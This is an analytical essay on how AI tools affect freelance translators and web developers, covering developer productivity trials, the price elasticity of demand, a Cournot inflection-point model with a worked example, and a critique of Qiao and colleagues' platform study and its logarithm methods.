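### What experiments with developers found

The most famous estimate, and one of the oldest, comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, took 55.8 percent less time. *Dear Diary* (2024) reports that 95 professionals took part in spring 2022 and that the two groups did not differ significantly in how many finished. In the formula,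 55.8 percent less time is a *k* of about 2.3. With *s* at 0.4, that raises output per hour on the whole store by 29 percent.

Writing an HTTP server is closer to freelance web work than most experimental assignments are, but few programming tasks are so well specified. Participants could see the tests their program had to pass, and the models' training data probably included many similar servers. Several of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

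Gains are usually smaller in companies. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports that developers with AI were about 21 percent faster in a randomised trial inside one firm. Cui and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a large unnamed company, each of which gave a random subset of developers an AI assistant for their ordinary work. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26 percent more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced developers gained more. Across occupations, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found smaller gains in the field, at 15 to 30 percent, than in controlled experiments, at 20 to 60 percent. More than 70 percent of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks.

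METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, then got the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real assignments in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether to allow AI on each assignment. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, so they produced about 16 percent less per hour. They had predicted that AI would save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

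The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had very strict standards for new contributions. The developers knew them so well that AI could add little to their knowledge. The choice of tasks may also have mattered. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had submitted small, clearly defined tasks and left out large projects built from scratch, where AI might have saved more time.

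The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In August of that year, METR (2026) started a second experiment with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and more than 800 assignments. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither result rules out no effect.

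METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The speedup would probably have been larger on the tasks that developers held back.

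The newest field evidence comes from Microsoft, where Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers who began using AI agents (Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI) in early January 2026. They counted merged pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a project has accepted, and used the output of non-users to estimate how many the adopters would have merged without the agents. By the end of April, the adopters had merged 24 percent more than that estimate, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent. The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

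These engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24 percent is the gain from adding agents, and the total gain from AI could be larger. But the figure may overstate the effect of agents, because engineers chose whether to use them, and people who expect to benefit are likely to start first. The number of merged pull requests also rises when people split the same work into smaller pieces. Microsoft, which employs the researchers, sells one of the two tools. Engineers merged 50 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one, but they may use agents more when they have a lot of easy code to write.

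Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two measures can differ because people use AI for extras they would otherwise have skipped. A freelancer might add an animated banner to the store in a few minutes, but the client may not pay anything for it. Even the lower figures may be too high, given how wrong METR's developers were about their own speed in 2025.

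### How far the results carry over to freelance work

None of these experiments timed developers building a complete website for a paying client. Michels and colleagues suspect that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or even slows developers down, in old, complicated projects, though they know of no study designed to test this. If they are right, a freelancer building a new store should fare better with AI than METR's developers did in 2025. AI is less promising for repairing old websites, which freelancers also do. But a newly hired freelancer doesn't have five years' knowledge of the code, so an AI tool that can explain it may be more useful to them than it was to METR's participants.

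The company studies give a rough idea of how much AI speeds up coding, but they are a poor guide to the rest of a freelance job. Software engineers in a large company often have colleagues who decide what to build, deal with customers and review code, whereas a freelancer may do all of it alone. That makes *s* smaller for the freelancer, so 24 percent more pull requests does not mean 24 percent more finished websites. For a new site built with tools up to early 2026, a reasonable guess is a gain of about a quarter in output per hour. The gain could be considerably higher for developers who let agents do the coding, connecting and testing in one run.

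A gain of that size would let the developer finish the store in 80 hours instead of 100. On a fixed-price contract, the developer earns the same amount for 20 fewer hours of work. On an hourly contract at an unchanged rate, the client pays for 20 fewer hours, and the developer needs 25 percent more jobs to bill as many hours as before.

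## When cheaper work means more jobs and when it means fewer

Whether the online store's developer gets enough extra work to fill the saved hours depends on how far prices fall and how strongly clients respond. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Imas and a co-author give the usual rule that cheaper work leads to more hiring if *e* is above 1 and less hiring if it is below 1. Jet engines and autopilots made airline pilots more productive, yet *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) still lists pilots among the occupations with too few people.

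### What a 40 percent saving does to paid hours

Suppose AI cuts the hours per job by 40 percent and competition lowers the price in step. Each job now takes 0.6 of the old hours and costs 0.6 of the old price. Clients respond by buying 0.6^(−e) times as many jobs, so the total number of hours they buy changes by the factor

0.6 × 0.6^(−e) = 0.6^(1 − e)

Freelancers lose 23 percent of their paid hours at an elasticity of 0.5 and gain 67 percent at an elasticity of 2. Clients still pay the same amount per hour worked, so freelancers' total income changes by the same percentage as their hours.

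The formula covers only clients who still hire someone. If some clients switch to self-service, the factor has to be multiplied by the share who don't.

| Elasticity | Jobs bought | Hours bought | Hours bought if 30% of clients switch to self-service | Share of clients who can switch before hours fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 times | 0.77 times | 0.54 times | none |
| 1 | 1.67 times | 1.00 times | 0.70 times | none |
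| 1.5 | 2.15 times | 1.29 times | 0.90 times | 23% |
| 2 | 2.78 times | 1.67 times | 1.17 times | 40% |

At an elasticity of 2, the share of clients who can leave before paid hours fall equals the share of hours that AI saves. That share is 20 percent for the developer of the online store and, with the time saving that Merali measured, 31 percent for translators. Translators could therefore lose a larger share of clients before their hours fell, but they are also likely to lose far more, because a shop can translate a product page with a single request. The calculation assumes that the clients who leave were average buyers. If those with the smallest jobs leave first, hours fall by less.

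The price of a job may fall by less than the time it takes. If a 40 percent saving in time lowers the price by only 20 percent, paid hours are multiplied by 0.6 × 0.8^(−e), where e is the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2 this is 0.94, so hours fall by about 6 percent even though clients respond strongly to price. If the price doesn't fall at all, paid hours drop by 40 percent whatever the elasticity, although freelancers keep their income and gain free time.

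Clients have costs besides the freelancer's fee. A shop owner who orders a website pays for photographs and hosting, and spends time answering the developer's questions. If the fee is 60 percent of the total, cutting it by 40 percent makes the whole project only 24 percent cheaper. Even if clients respond to the total cost with an elasticity of 2, the developer's hours rise by 4 percent.

An elasticity slightly above 1 may also be too low to protect workers when AI can take the new jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulated a labour market in which firms could hire AI workers as well as people. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. It rose by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8, because firms grew enough to give AI new positions instead of existing ones. AI did about a third of the work in either case. A simulation can't show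 what the elasticity is in any real trade, but these results are a reason not to treat 1 as a safe threshold.

### What is known about clients' response to price

There appears to be no published estimate of the price elasticity of demand for freelance translation or freelance websites, so the available evidence is indirect. The American Translators Association's *Why Can't I Raise My Rates?* explains translators' fees through supply and demand. For example, it says each translator becomes less valuable to the market as more people offer the same language pair. But it gives no figure for how much more translation clients buy when prices fall.

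People use far more translation when it is nearly free, as the volume of the European Commission's machine translation shows, but they don't buy the extra translation from translators. The US translation industry's revenue fell between 2012 and 2021 after adjusting for inflation. If translators' prices were falling over that period, a price elasticity of demand above 1 should have raised total spending. But revenue also falls when clients switch to self-service, so we can't tell from the decline how the remaining clients respond to price.

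Translation prices may hardly have changed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study by Yilmaz and colleagues in which freelance translators' earnings fell after Google improved its translation tool, without significant changes in price. This casts doubt on the assumption that prices fall in step with hours, at least for that period. The episode also can't be used to estimate a price elasticity, since clients bought less at roughly the same price because they had found a substitute.

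The case for a high elasticity is stronger for websites and other software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a rebound effect, in which lower development costs make it worthwhile to build software for individual, temporary or unusual needs that nobody would have paid to meet before. According to the paper, whether total demand grows by more than costs fall is still an open empirical question.

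The price of a typical job also matters. In the records that Qiao and colleagues collected, the average job cost about $320 in translation and $2,226 in web development. A 40 percent discount saves a translation client $128, while using an AI tool instead of a translator saves nearly the whole $320. The same discount on a website saves $890, which could bring in small shops that couldn't afford a developer before.

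Data on finished software are less encouraging. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI coding tools, including agents that work on their own, made 180 percent more code changes but released only 30 percent more software. The cost of a finished product has probably fallen much less than the cost of its code, so clients may get only a modest discount.

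The same researchers then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to reach a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether these apps are poor or whether people need more time to find them. If customers' attention is limited, a shop that buys a website to attract them has less reason to order a second one. However, app use is a poor measure of clients' orders, and the data leave out software that companies build for themselves.

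Companies' hiring is closer to a measure of demand for programmers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub. Firms found it easier to buy GitHub Copilot during scheduled contract reviews, and the review dates had been set before Copilot existed, so the study compared firms with early and late reviews. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of an early review, technical hiring fell by 29 percent after a year, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39. Departures and the total number of technical staff didn't change.

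These firms would probably have needed more programmers if they had wanted much more software at the lower cost, but any extra software they built in the first year didn't make up for the labour they saved. The result covers large companies and the tools of 2023 to mid-2025, and companies may need more than a year to find new uses for cheaper software.

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report for OpenAI, gives demand elasticities for more than 900 occupations, with software developers and graphic designers among the most elastic. OpenAI got these values by asking a language model how much more customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent, and Richmond describes them as rough indicators. For teachers, the model's answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, while a study in Wisconsin had measured 0.72. OpenAI has also used the framework inconsistently.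 Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists software developers among the occupations that will "reorganize", a group that Richmond defines as having too little elasticity to absorb the productivity gains.

The closest experiment on freelance clients raised prices instead of lowering them. *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (Horton, 2017) reports that a large platform randomly set a minimum wage of $2, $3 or $4 an hour on some of almost 160,000 new hourly job posts and left the rest without one. Freelancers who bid below the minimum had to raise their bids, and neither they nor the clients knew about the experiment. Clients hired only slightly less often when there was a minimum. Hours worked fell by as much as 30 percent in some groups of jobs likely to pay low wages, but about half of the drop came from clients choosing more productive freelancers, who needed less time.

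Clients in the experiment had already posted their jobs when the minimum applied, so the results couldn't show whether a higher price would have stopped them from posting. The platform later introduced a minimum wage for everyone, and the published version, Horton (2025), reports a large drop in posts for the jobs it affected. Price therefore seems to matter most when a client is deciding whether to post a job at all, which is also when the client can choose AI instead. These jobs paid very little, however, while translators in Qiao and colleagues' data earned an average of about $22 an hour and web developers about $29.

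Evidence on the self-service share is just as thin. Anthropic (2025) compared similar tasks that customers gave its models through its programming interface. Customers used the models 0.29 percent less for tasks that cost 1 percent more, so making AI cheaper would probably not increase its use much. The quality and convenience of AI tools are more likely to determine how many clients leave freelancers. A fall in job posts doesn't measure this share, since clients also stop posting for other reasons. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) recommends measuring whether people continue to use and maintain the software they make with AI.

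On this evidence, elasticity seems likely to be below 1 for the work that clients still give to translators and could plausibly be above 1 for small websites, but neither is established.

### A model with an inflection point

Qiao and colleagues theorize that the same trade can first gain and then lose work as AI improves. Their theory combines lower costs for freelancers with a shrinking number of interested clients. If they are right, translators and web developers may be at different stages.

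It uses Cournot competition, named after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Each seller chooses how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given, and the total amount on sale determines the price. There are *n* identical workers who offer the same service, and worker *i* sells *q*ᵢ jobs. The share of a job's tasks that AI can complete is *a*, from 0 to 1. A job costs a worker *c* without AI and (1 − a)c with it. The price is

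p = S(a) − b·Σq

where Σq is the total number of jobs sold and *b* is how much each extra job lowers the price. S(a) is the market potential, the price at which clients would stop buying altogether. It shrinks as *a* rises, because more clients find that AI can do the job for them.

One more job brings in the price *p* but reduces the price of all the worker's other jobs, which costs b·q. Workers keep adding jobs until the gain equals the cost of the work:

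p − b·q = (1 − a)c

Since all workers are the same, each sells *q* jobs and the price is S(a) − b·n·q. Substituting this into the equation gives

q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] / [b(n + 1)]

An improvement in AI affects this quantity in two ways. It lowers the cost of a job, at a rate of *c* for each unit of *a*, and it lowers what clients will pay, at a rate of S′(a), which is negative. Each worker's number of jobs rises as long as the cost saving is larger, and peaks where

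S′(a) + c = 0

Qiao and colleagues call this value of *a* the inflection point, though mathematicians would call it a maximum. They call the period before it the honeymoon phase and the period after it the substitution phase. They argue that, when ChatGPT came out, it had passed the inflection point for translation but hadn't reached it for web development. The journal version uses the same model.

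The inflection point doesn't depend on *n* or *b*. Freelancers on a platform bid prices instead of choosing quantities, but if their bidding pushed the price down to cost, the total number of jobs would be [S(a) − (1 − a)c]/b, which still peaks at the same value of *a*.

### A worked case

If S(a) = 100 − 60a², c = 40, b = 1 and n = 9, then S′(a) = −120a, and the inflection point, where −120a + 40 = 0, is a = 1/3. In the table, one unit of working time is the time a job takes without AI.

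| For each worker | No AI (a = 0) | Inflection point (a = 1/3) | Advanced AI (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 6 | 6.67 | 4.74 |
| Price per job | 46 | 33.3 | 8.74 |
| Revenue | 276 | 222 | 41.4 |
| Cost of the work | 240 | 178 | 19.0 |
| Profit | 36 | 44.4 | 22.5 |
| Units of working time | 6 | 4.44 | 0.47 |

Jobs rise by 11 percent up to the inflection point and then fall. The price per job falls the whole time. Substituting *q* into the price equation gives

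p = [S(a) + n(1 − a)c] / (n + 1)

and both terms in the brackets shrink as *a* rises. The price therefore falls at every level of AI ability, for any market that shrinks as AI improves. With nine workers, competition passes nine tenths of each saving in cost on to clients.

Revenue always starts to fall before the inflection point, because at that point the number of jobs has stopped rising while the price is still dropping. Qiao and colleagues prove that jobs and profit rise until the inflection point and that revenue falls after it, but their proposition does not cover revenue before it. In the worked case, revenue falls from the first improvement in AI and is down by almost a fifth when jobs peak. With the other numbers unchanged, revenue would rise at first if there were fewer than five competing workers, but with five or more it falls from the start.

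Profit rises during the honeymoon only because each job takes less work. Between a = 0 and a = 1/3, a worker's revenue falls by 54 and the cost of the work falls by 62. For a freelancer, that cost is mostly their own time, so the saving is worth 62 to them only if they can sell the freed hours elsewhere at the same value or want the time off. A freelancer who needs a certain amount of money each month would be worse off at the peak of the honeymoon than before AI, with more jobs but 26 percent fewer hours of work and 19 percent less revenue.

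The result also fits the elasticity rule. In the worked example, the market's elasticity is about 0.85 without AI and falls as the price drops, so cheaper work reduces paid hours even though the number of jobs grows.

Qiao and colleagues' supporting estimates are hard to reconcile with a falling price, because web developers' earnings rose by about two thirds while their number of jobs rose by only 6 percent. Jobs may have become larger, but the model doesn't allow for that.

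### What the assumptions contribute

The hump shape depends on the assumption that S(a) is concave, meaning that each improvement in AI takes away more demand than the last. Qiao and colleagues expect this because clients who use AI recommend it to others, knowledge about how to use it spreads, and companies build specialised software once AI is good enough at a type of job. These reasons are plausible for the early years of a technology, but adoption usually slows later, when only the most reluctant clients are left. The number of jobs could then rise, fall and rise again.

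Other shapes of S(a) give different results with the same workers and costs. If S(a) falls in a straight line from 100 to 70, jobs per worker rise steadily from 6 to 7. If it falls in a straight line to 40, jobs per worker fall steadily from 6 to 4, with no initial rise. If clients leave quickly at first and more slowly later, as in S(a) = 100 − 60√a, jobs per worker fall from 6 to 3.75 and then recover slightly to 4.

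Qiao and colleagues also assume that the market shrinks more slowly than costs fall when AI can do nothing, and faster than costs fall when AI can do everything. These two conditions guarantee a honeymoon phase at the start and a substitution phase at the end. Because the model assumes that every occupation passes through both phases, it does not show that web development must eventually follow translation into substitution.

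The theory is also hard to test because nobody has measured *a* or S(a) for either trade. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it makes no quantitative predictions. Any trade that gains work can be placed before its inflection point, and any trade that loses work can be placed after it. The theory rules out only one sequence, in which a trade loses work and later regains it as AI improves, but this would happen if clients left quickly at first.

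The fixed number of workers matters because freelancers join and leave platforms easily, and AI makes it easier for newcomers to offer a service. In the worked case, two newcomers would be enough to cancel the honeymoon, since jobs per worker at *a* = 1/3 would be 5.56 instead of 6.67, fewer than the 6 before AI. Departures have the opposite effect. If four of the nine workers had left by the time *a* reached 0.9, the other five would have 7.9 jobs each, more than at any point in the table, even though the market as a whole had shrunk by more than a quarter. A rise in jobs per active freelancer can therefore mean that the market is shrinking.

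Treating all jobs as identical hides changes in the mix of work. Suppose translators have eight leaflets at €100 each and two contracts at €600 each, an average of €200 per job. If clients translate all the leaflets themselves, the average price triples to €600, even though no translator has raised a fee and total income has fallen from €2,000 to €1,200. A rising average price therefore does not prove that translators' work has become more valuable. The model also leaves out differences in skill, although clients in Horton's experiment switched to more productive freelancers when low bids disappeared.

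The model's most serious gap is that it leaves out planning, which is central to how Qiao and colleagues explain the difference between the two trades. They note that the tasks within a job are "largely conceptual and implicit" in their paper. The equations describe a job only by *a*, the share of its tasks that is automated, so a website and a translation that are each 60 percent automated are equivalent, whether the remaining work is proofreading or deciding what the site should do. Unlike Gans and Goldfarb's model, theirs also doesn't let the rest of the job gain value when AI does its share well. If developers used the time they saved to make better sites, clients might be willing to pay more, and S(a) could rise with *a* for a while.

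The model could represent planning if it measured separately what a professional can do with AI and what a client can do with AI but without a professional. The first measure would determine the cost of a job, and the second would determine how far the market shrinks. For translating a product page, the two are almost equal, because the shop and the translator can type the same request. For building a website, the first may be much higher, because the developer knows what to ask for and how to check the result.

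In the worked case, suppose AI can do 60 percent of a developer's tasks when the developer uses it but only 20 percent when a client does. Each developer then has 8.16 jobs, more than at the original inflection point. If better tools let clients reach 60 percent as well, the number falls to 6.24, with no change in what developers can do.

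## The study that compared translators and web developers

Qiao and colleagues built the inflection-point model to explain a contrast in their own data. After ChatGPT's release, translators on one large freelance platform lost work and web developers gained it, compared with freelancers who design buildings. They posted the study in December 2023 and revised it in August 2024. *AI and Freelancers* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2024), a shorter version for a January 2025 conference, gives the same main estimates to three decimal places. The abstract of their 2026 journal version reports both the loss and the gain but gives no percentages.

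### The freelancers in the data

The platform shows each freelancer's work history, including job titles, dates, prices and ratings. The researchers collected the histories of 7,181 translators, 13,230 web developers and 6,293 construction designers. They dropped anyone who had not accepted a job before November 2022, which left 5,734 translators, 10,778 developers and 5,418 designers. They recorded the jobs each person accepted, and what those jobs paid, in each month from May to October 2022 and from January to October 2023.

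The study counts only jobs in a person's own trade, which made up 64.5 percent of the jobs translators accepted and 80.2 percent of those developers accepted. If a translator replaces a lost translation job with a proofreading job, the study records a loss even if the translator's total income stays the same.

Next, the researchers paired translators and developers with construction designers who had similar records. This left 2,276 people in the translation comparison and 3,139 in the web comparison, including the designers. The results therefore cover fewer than two in five of the active translators and fewer than three in ten of the active developers.

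Pairing also changed which freelancers the study describes. Construction design jobs usually cost more than translations and less than websites, so translators with expensive jobs and developers with cheap ones were the easiest to pair. Pairing lowered the typical price of a developer's job in the sample from about $1,030 to about $610 (a geometric average, which a few huge projects distort less than an ordinary average). It raised the typical price of a translation from about $230 to $280. Qiao and colleagues attribute the developers' gain to the complexity of web projects, but they measured it among developers who mostly do smaller ones.

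Freelancers who stop working stay in the data with zero jobs, so departures cannot inflate the average. But newcomers are missing, because everyone in the sample had worked on the platform before ChatGPT. The web sample may also lean towards successful developers. The platform limits how many profiles a search returns, and for the conference version Qiao and colleagues started with exactly 15,000 developers, which looks like that limit. If the search lists busy freelancers first, the study missed many of the developers who struggle to find work.

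### The main estimates and the checks on them

| Change relative to construction designers | Translators | Web developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per month | −9.0% | +6.4% |
| Own-trade jobs as a share of all jobs accepted | −5.7 points | +6.4 points |
| Earnings from own-trade jobs | −29.7% | +66.5% |

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain any of the six figures. Translators' estimated job losses grew from −0.077 in January 2023 to −0.134 in September (in logarithms, where −0.1 means a fall of roughly 10 percent). Qiao and colleagues plausibly suggest that clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator.

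The developers' gain appeared all at once. In January 2023, the estimate for jobs was already 0.070, and the estimate for earnings was 0.554, higher than its average for the whole period. Qiao and colleagues think developers could use ChatGPT immediately. But a productivity effect also requires clients to order more, and they would have had to do so within about two months of the release. An abrupt change among the construction designers would produce the same pattern.

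The change was probably not just seasonal. The study's data from before the release cover only May to October, so there is no earlier winter to compare with January 2023. But a gain caused by a winter lull in construction design should have faded by the following summer, and the estimates for May to October 2023 are about as large as those for the winter.

The study's test for gaps between the groups before the release is stricter for jobs than for earnings. In June 2022, translators' earnings relative to designers' were about 28 percent higher than in October, but the difference was not significant. The test could therefore have missed a moderate difference in earnings trends.

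The researchers repeated the analysis in three other ways. In the conference version, they kept more than half of the active freelancers, far more than in the pairing, and gave more weight to those who resembled the other group. They also allowed each trade to follow its own trend. Finally, they used a synthetic control, a blend of construction designers weighted so that their combined record before the release tracks that of the translators or developers.

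| Method | Translators' jobs | Translators' earnings | Developers' jobs | Developers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing (main estimate) | −9.0% | −29.7% | +6.4% | +66.5% |
| Separate trend for each trade | −6.2% | −24.2% | +4.3% | +46.5% |
| Synthetic control | −5.4% | −15.5% | +3.9% | +23.1% |
| Reweighting | −4.0% | −11.6% | +3.6% | +32.7% |

The effects have the same direction under all four methods, but the main estimate is the largest in every column. The estimated gain in developers' earnings ranges from 23 to 67 percent, depending on the method. All four also use construction designers as the comparison group, so none of them can reveal a problem with that choice.

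### Logarithms of months without work

Taken at face value, the main estimates for web developers imply that each job paid about 56 percent more than before (1.665 / 1.064 = 1.565). Much of that rise probably comes from how the study calculates percentages.

The study uses logarithms of jobs and earnings, but most months contain zeros, which have no logarithm. The records include a job price for only about 19 percent of the translators' months and 21 percent of the developers'. The regressions include every month for every person, so the researchers must have adjusted the zeros somehow, and the usual method is to add 1 before taking the logarithm.

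Adding 1 to earnings before taking the log means that a month without work counts as 0 and a month with one $600 job counts as log(601), or 6.4. Going from $600 to $1,200 adds only 0.69. The method therefore gives about nine times as much weight to getting one ordinary job after having none as to doubling one's income.

A rough calculation, which the study does not make, suggests that the earnings estimates mostly reflect whether freelancers had any job in their trade in a given month. In most months, the share of a freelancer's jobs that are in their own trade is either 0, because they had no such job, or close to 1, so the change in this share is close to the change in the chance of having any such job. For developers, the share rose by 6.4 percentage points, and the logarithm of the typical job price among the paired developers is 6.4. Multiplying the two gives 0.064 × 6.4 = 0.41, out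 of a total earnings estimate of 0.51. For translators, the same calculation gives 0.057 × 5.6 = 0.32, out of 0.35.

The remainder, 0.10 for developers and 0.03 for translators, includes any change in earnings in the months when people worked. Because they worked in only about a fifth of months, even a small remainder could reflect a large change in those earnings. The estimates therefore can't show whether developers' jobs paid better after ChatGPT.

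Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, explain why such estimates are not percentages. The percentage increase in income from zero to $600 is undefined. A log-like transformation still assigns a size to that change, but the size depends on the unit of measurement. If a treatment changes how many people have a non-zero outcome, researchers can get an effect of any magnitude by choosing the unit.

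Multiplying the data by a large number changes the estimate by approximately the logarithm of that number times the change in the share of people above zero. If Qiao and colleagues had measured the same earnings in cents instead of dollars, the estimate for developers would have risen by about 0.29, which is the logarithm of 100 (4.6) times 0.064. The published gain of 66.5 percent would have become about 124 percent, and the translators' loss would have gone from 29.7 to about 46 percent.

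The problem is common in economics. Chen and Roth reran the analysis of ten articles from the *American Economic Review* that use a similar transformation, after multiplying each outcome by 100. The estimate more than doubled in five of them. Their recommended remedies include a Poisson regression, which can express the change in average earnings, zeros included, as a percentage of the original average. They also suggest estimating separately whether people have any work and how much those with work earn. All the checks on the translation and web results use the same logarithms as the main estimates.

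A typical freelancer in either trade had paid work in about one month in five. As a rough estimate, a change of around six percentage points in that share means about 30 percent more working months for developers and 30 percent fewer for translators.

The logarithm probably makes the effects on the number of jobs look too small. If the researchers added 1 to each count before taking the logarithm, the 6.4 percent is the rise in one plus the number of jobs, and the average developer took only 0.4 jobs a month. An extra job adds at most 0.69 to the logarithm, so an estimate of 0.062 implies at least about 0.09 extra jobs a month, over a fifth of the average. The same reasoning puts the translators' loss at about 0.14 of their 0.43 jobs a month, or nearly a third. These figures are approximate because the averages cover the whole sample over all sixteen months, not just the paired freelancers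 before the release.

### Ten of thirteen trades gained work

Qiao and colleagues applied the same method to eleven more trades, each from a different section of the platform or a different subsection of the same one. The table gives their estimates in logarithms, relative to construction design. The last column covers every job that clients filled in each trade between January 2022 and October 2023, including jobs that went to newcomers.

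| Trade | Jobs per worker | Part added by GPT-4 | All filled jobs in the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography | 0.214 | 0.094 | 0.251 |
| Marketing, PR and brand strategy | 0.191 | 0.074 | 0.057 |
| Data mining and management | 0.153 | 0.036 | 0.206 |
| Corporate and contract law | 0.122 | −0.005 | 0.156 |
| Project management | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.257 |
| Community management and tagging | 0.092 | −0.023 | 0.133 |
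| Game design and development | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.158 |
| Financial planning | 0.074 | −0.032 | 0.155 |
| Web development | 0.062 | 0.001 | no estimate |
| Information security and compliance | 0.055 | −0.064 | 0.197 |
| Language tutoring and interpretation | −0.071 | −0.044 | −0.196 |
| Professional and business writing | −0.079 | −0.043 | −0.276 |
| Translation | −0.094 | −0.025 | no estimate |

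The last column is the study's closest measure of demand, but it omits translation and web development. Both trades had too many freelancers for the platform's limit on data retrieval, so the researchers could not collect all their jobs. They measured how much work a sample of established translators and developers won, but not how much translation or web work clients bought in total.

The column also helps to check the logarithms, because hardly any week has zero jobs across a whole trade, so these estimates convert to percentages without trouble. Filled writing jobs fell by 24 percent, while the per-worker estimate converts to a fall of only 7.6 percent, which fits the suspicion that the per-worker counts understate the change. In marketing, the earnings estimate of 1.251 converts to a rise of 249 percent per worker, but marketers are very unlikely to have more than tripled their income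 when the number of filled marketing jobs rose by only 6 percent.

Photographers gained the most jobs, which is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because it mostly wrote text in 2023. Qiao and colleagues explain such gains by the creativity, professional skill and human contact that these trades need. Those needs may explain why ChatGPT didn't take work away from photographers, but not why it would bring them more. ChatGPT could have helped them write better proposals, but it would have helped construction designers in the same way.

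Evidence on other visual work points the opposite way. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) reports that Hui and colleagues found fewer jobs and lower pay among freelancers in design, image editing and art after the release of image generators, though Liu and colleagues found no such effect on image work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* summarizes a study by Demirci and colleagues that found a 17 percent drop in posts for image creation. These studies do not directly contradict the photography result, because a photographer who visits a client's shop offers something different from an illustrator, but they make it less likely that AI caused a boom in photography.

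A slump in construction design would be a simpler explanation for the gains, because it would make every other trade seem to have gained by comparison. Interest rates rose steeply during 2022, for instance, which tends to slow building. The researchers checked that AI had little effect on construction design, using an index of occupations' exposure to AI and the volume of Google searches that combine "ChatGPT" with the name of each trade. This supports the claim that ChatGPT had little effect on designers, but it doesn't rule out a slump with other causes.

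If each trade is compared with the middle of the table instead, translators still show a loss, but web developers no longer show a gain. The median of the thirteen estimates for jobs per worker is 0.091, for game design. Web development is 0.029 below the median, and translation is 0.185 below it, about twice the published loss. This is another rough calculation, because the study matched each trade with its own set of designers, and AI may have helped some of the trades in the middle.

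The results for related trades also support the finding that translators lost work. The three trades that lost work all deal in language, and they lost it relative to construction designers, the same group against which ten other trades appear to have gained. If construction design was shrinking, the true losses in translation and writing were larger than the study reports.

Some of the estimates depend heavily on the sample. In the conference version, Qiao and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.311 in photography instead of 0.214, and 0.258 in marketing instead of 0.191. The estimates for web development and translation are the same in both versions. Other platform studies found a loss of programming work, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* cites an estimated 21 percent loss in software and web development.

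### What GPT-4 added

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the original ChatGPT, on March 14, 2023, and the researchers estimated the effects of the two releases separately. For web developers, they estimated that jobs rose by 0.061 after the original release and by a further 0.001 after GPT-4, while earnings rose by 0.496 and a further 0.017. For translators, jobs fell by 0.074 and then by a further 0.025, but the second estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

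GPT-4 wrote better code than its predecessor, so if developers won work because AI made them faster, GPT-4 should have brought them more of it. It didn't, possibly because ChatGPT at first offered GPT-4 only to paying subscribers. Web development might also have been close to its inflection point, where further improvement makes little difference, but developers should then have started to lose work as they and their clients got used to the new model. The monthly estimates show no such fall by October 2023. The lack of any increase after GPT-4 fits at least as well with something other than AI having caused the jump in January.

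Qiao and colleagues see the GPT-4 results as support for their model, because no trade lost work after ChatGPT's release and then regained it after GPT-4's. But only three trades lost work after ChatGPT's release, so only those three could have contradicted the model. If each had an even chance of losing work again after GPT-4's release, all three would do so one time in eight. The three are also closely related, so they hardly count as independent tests.

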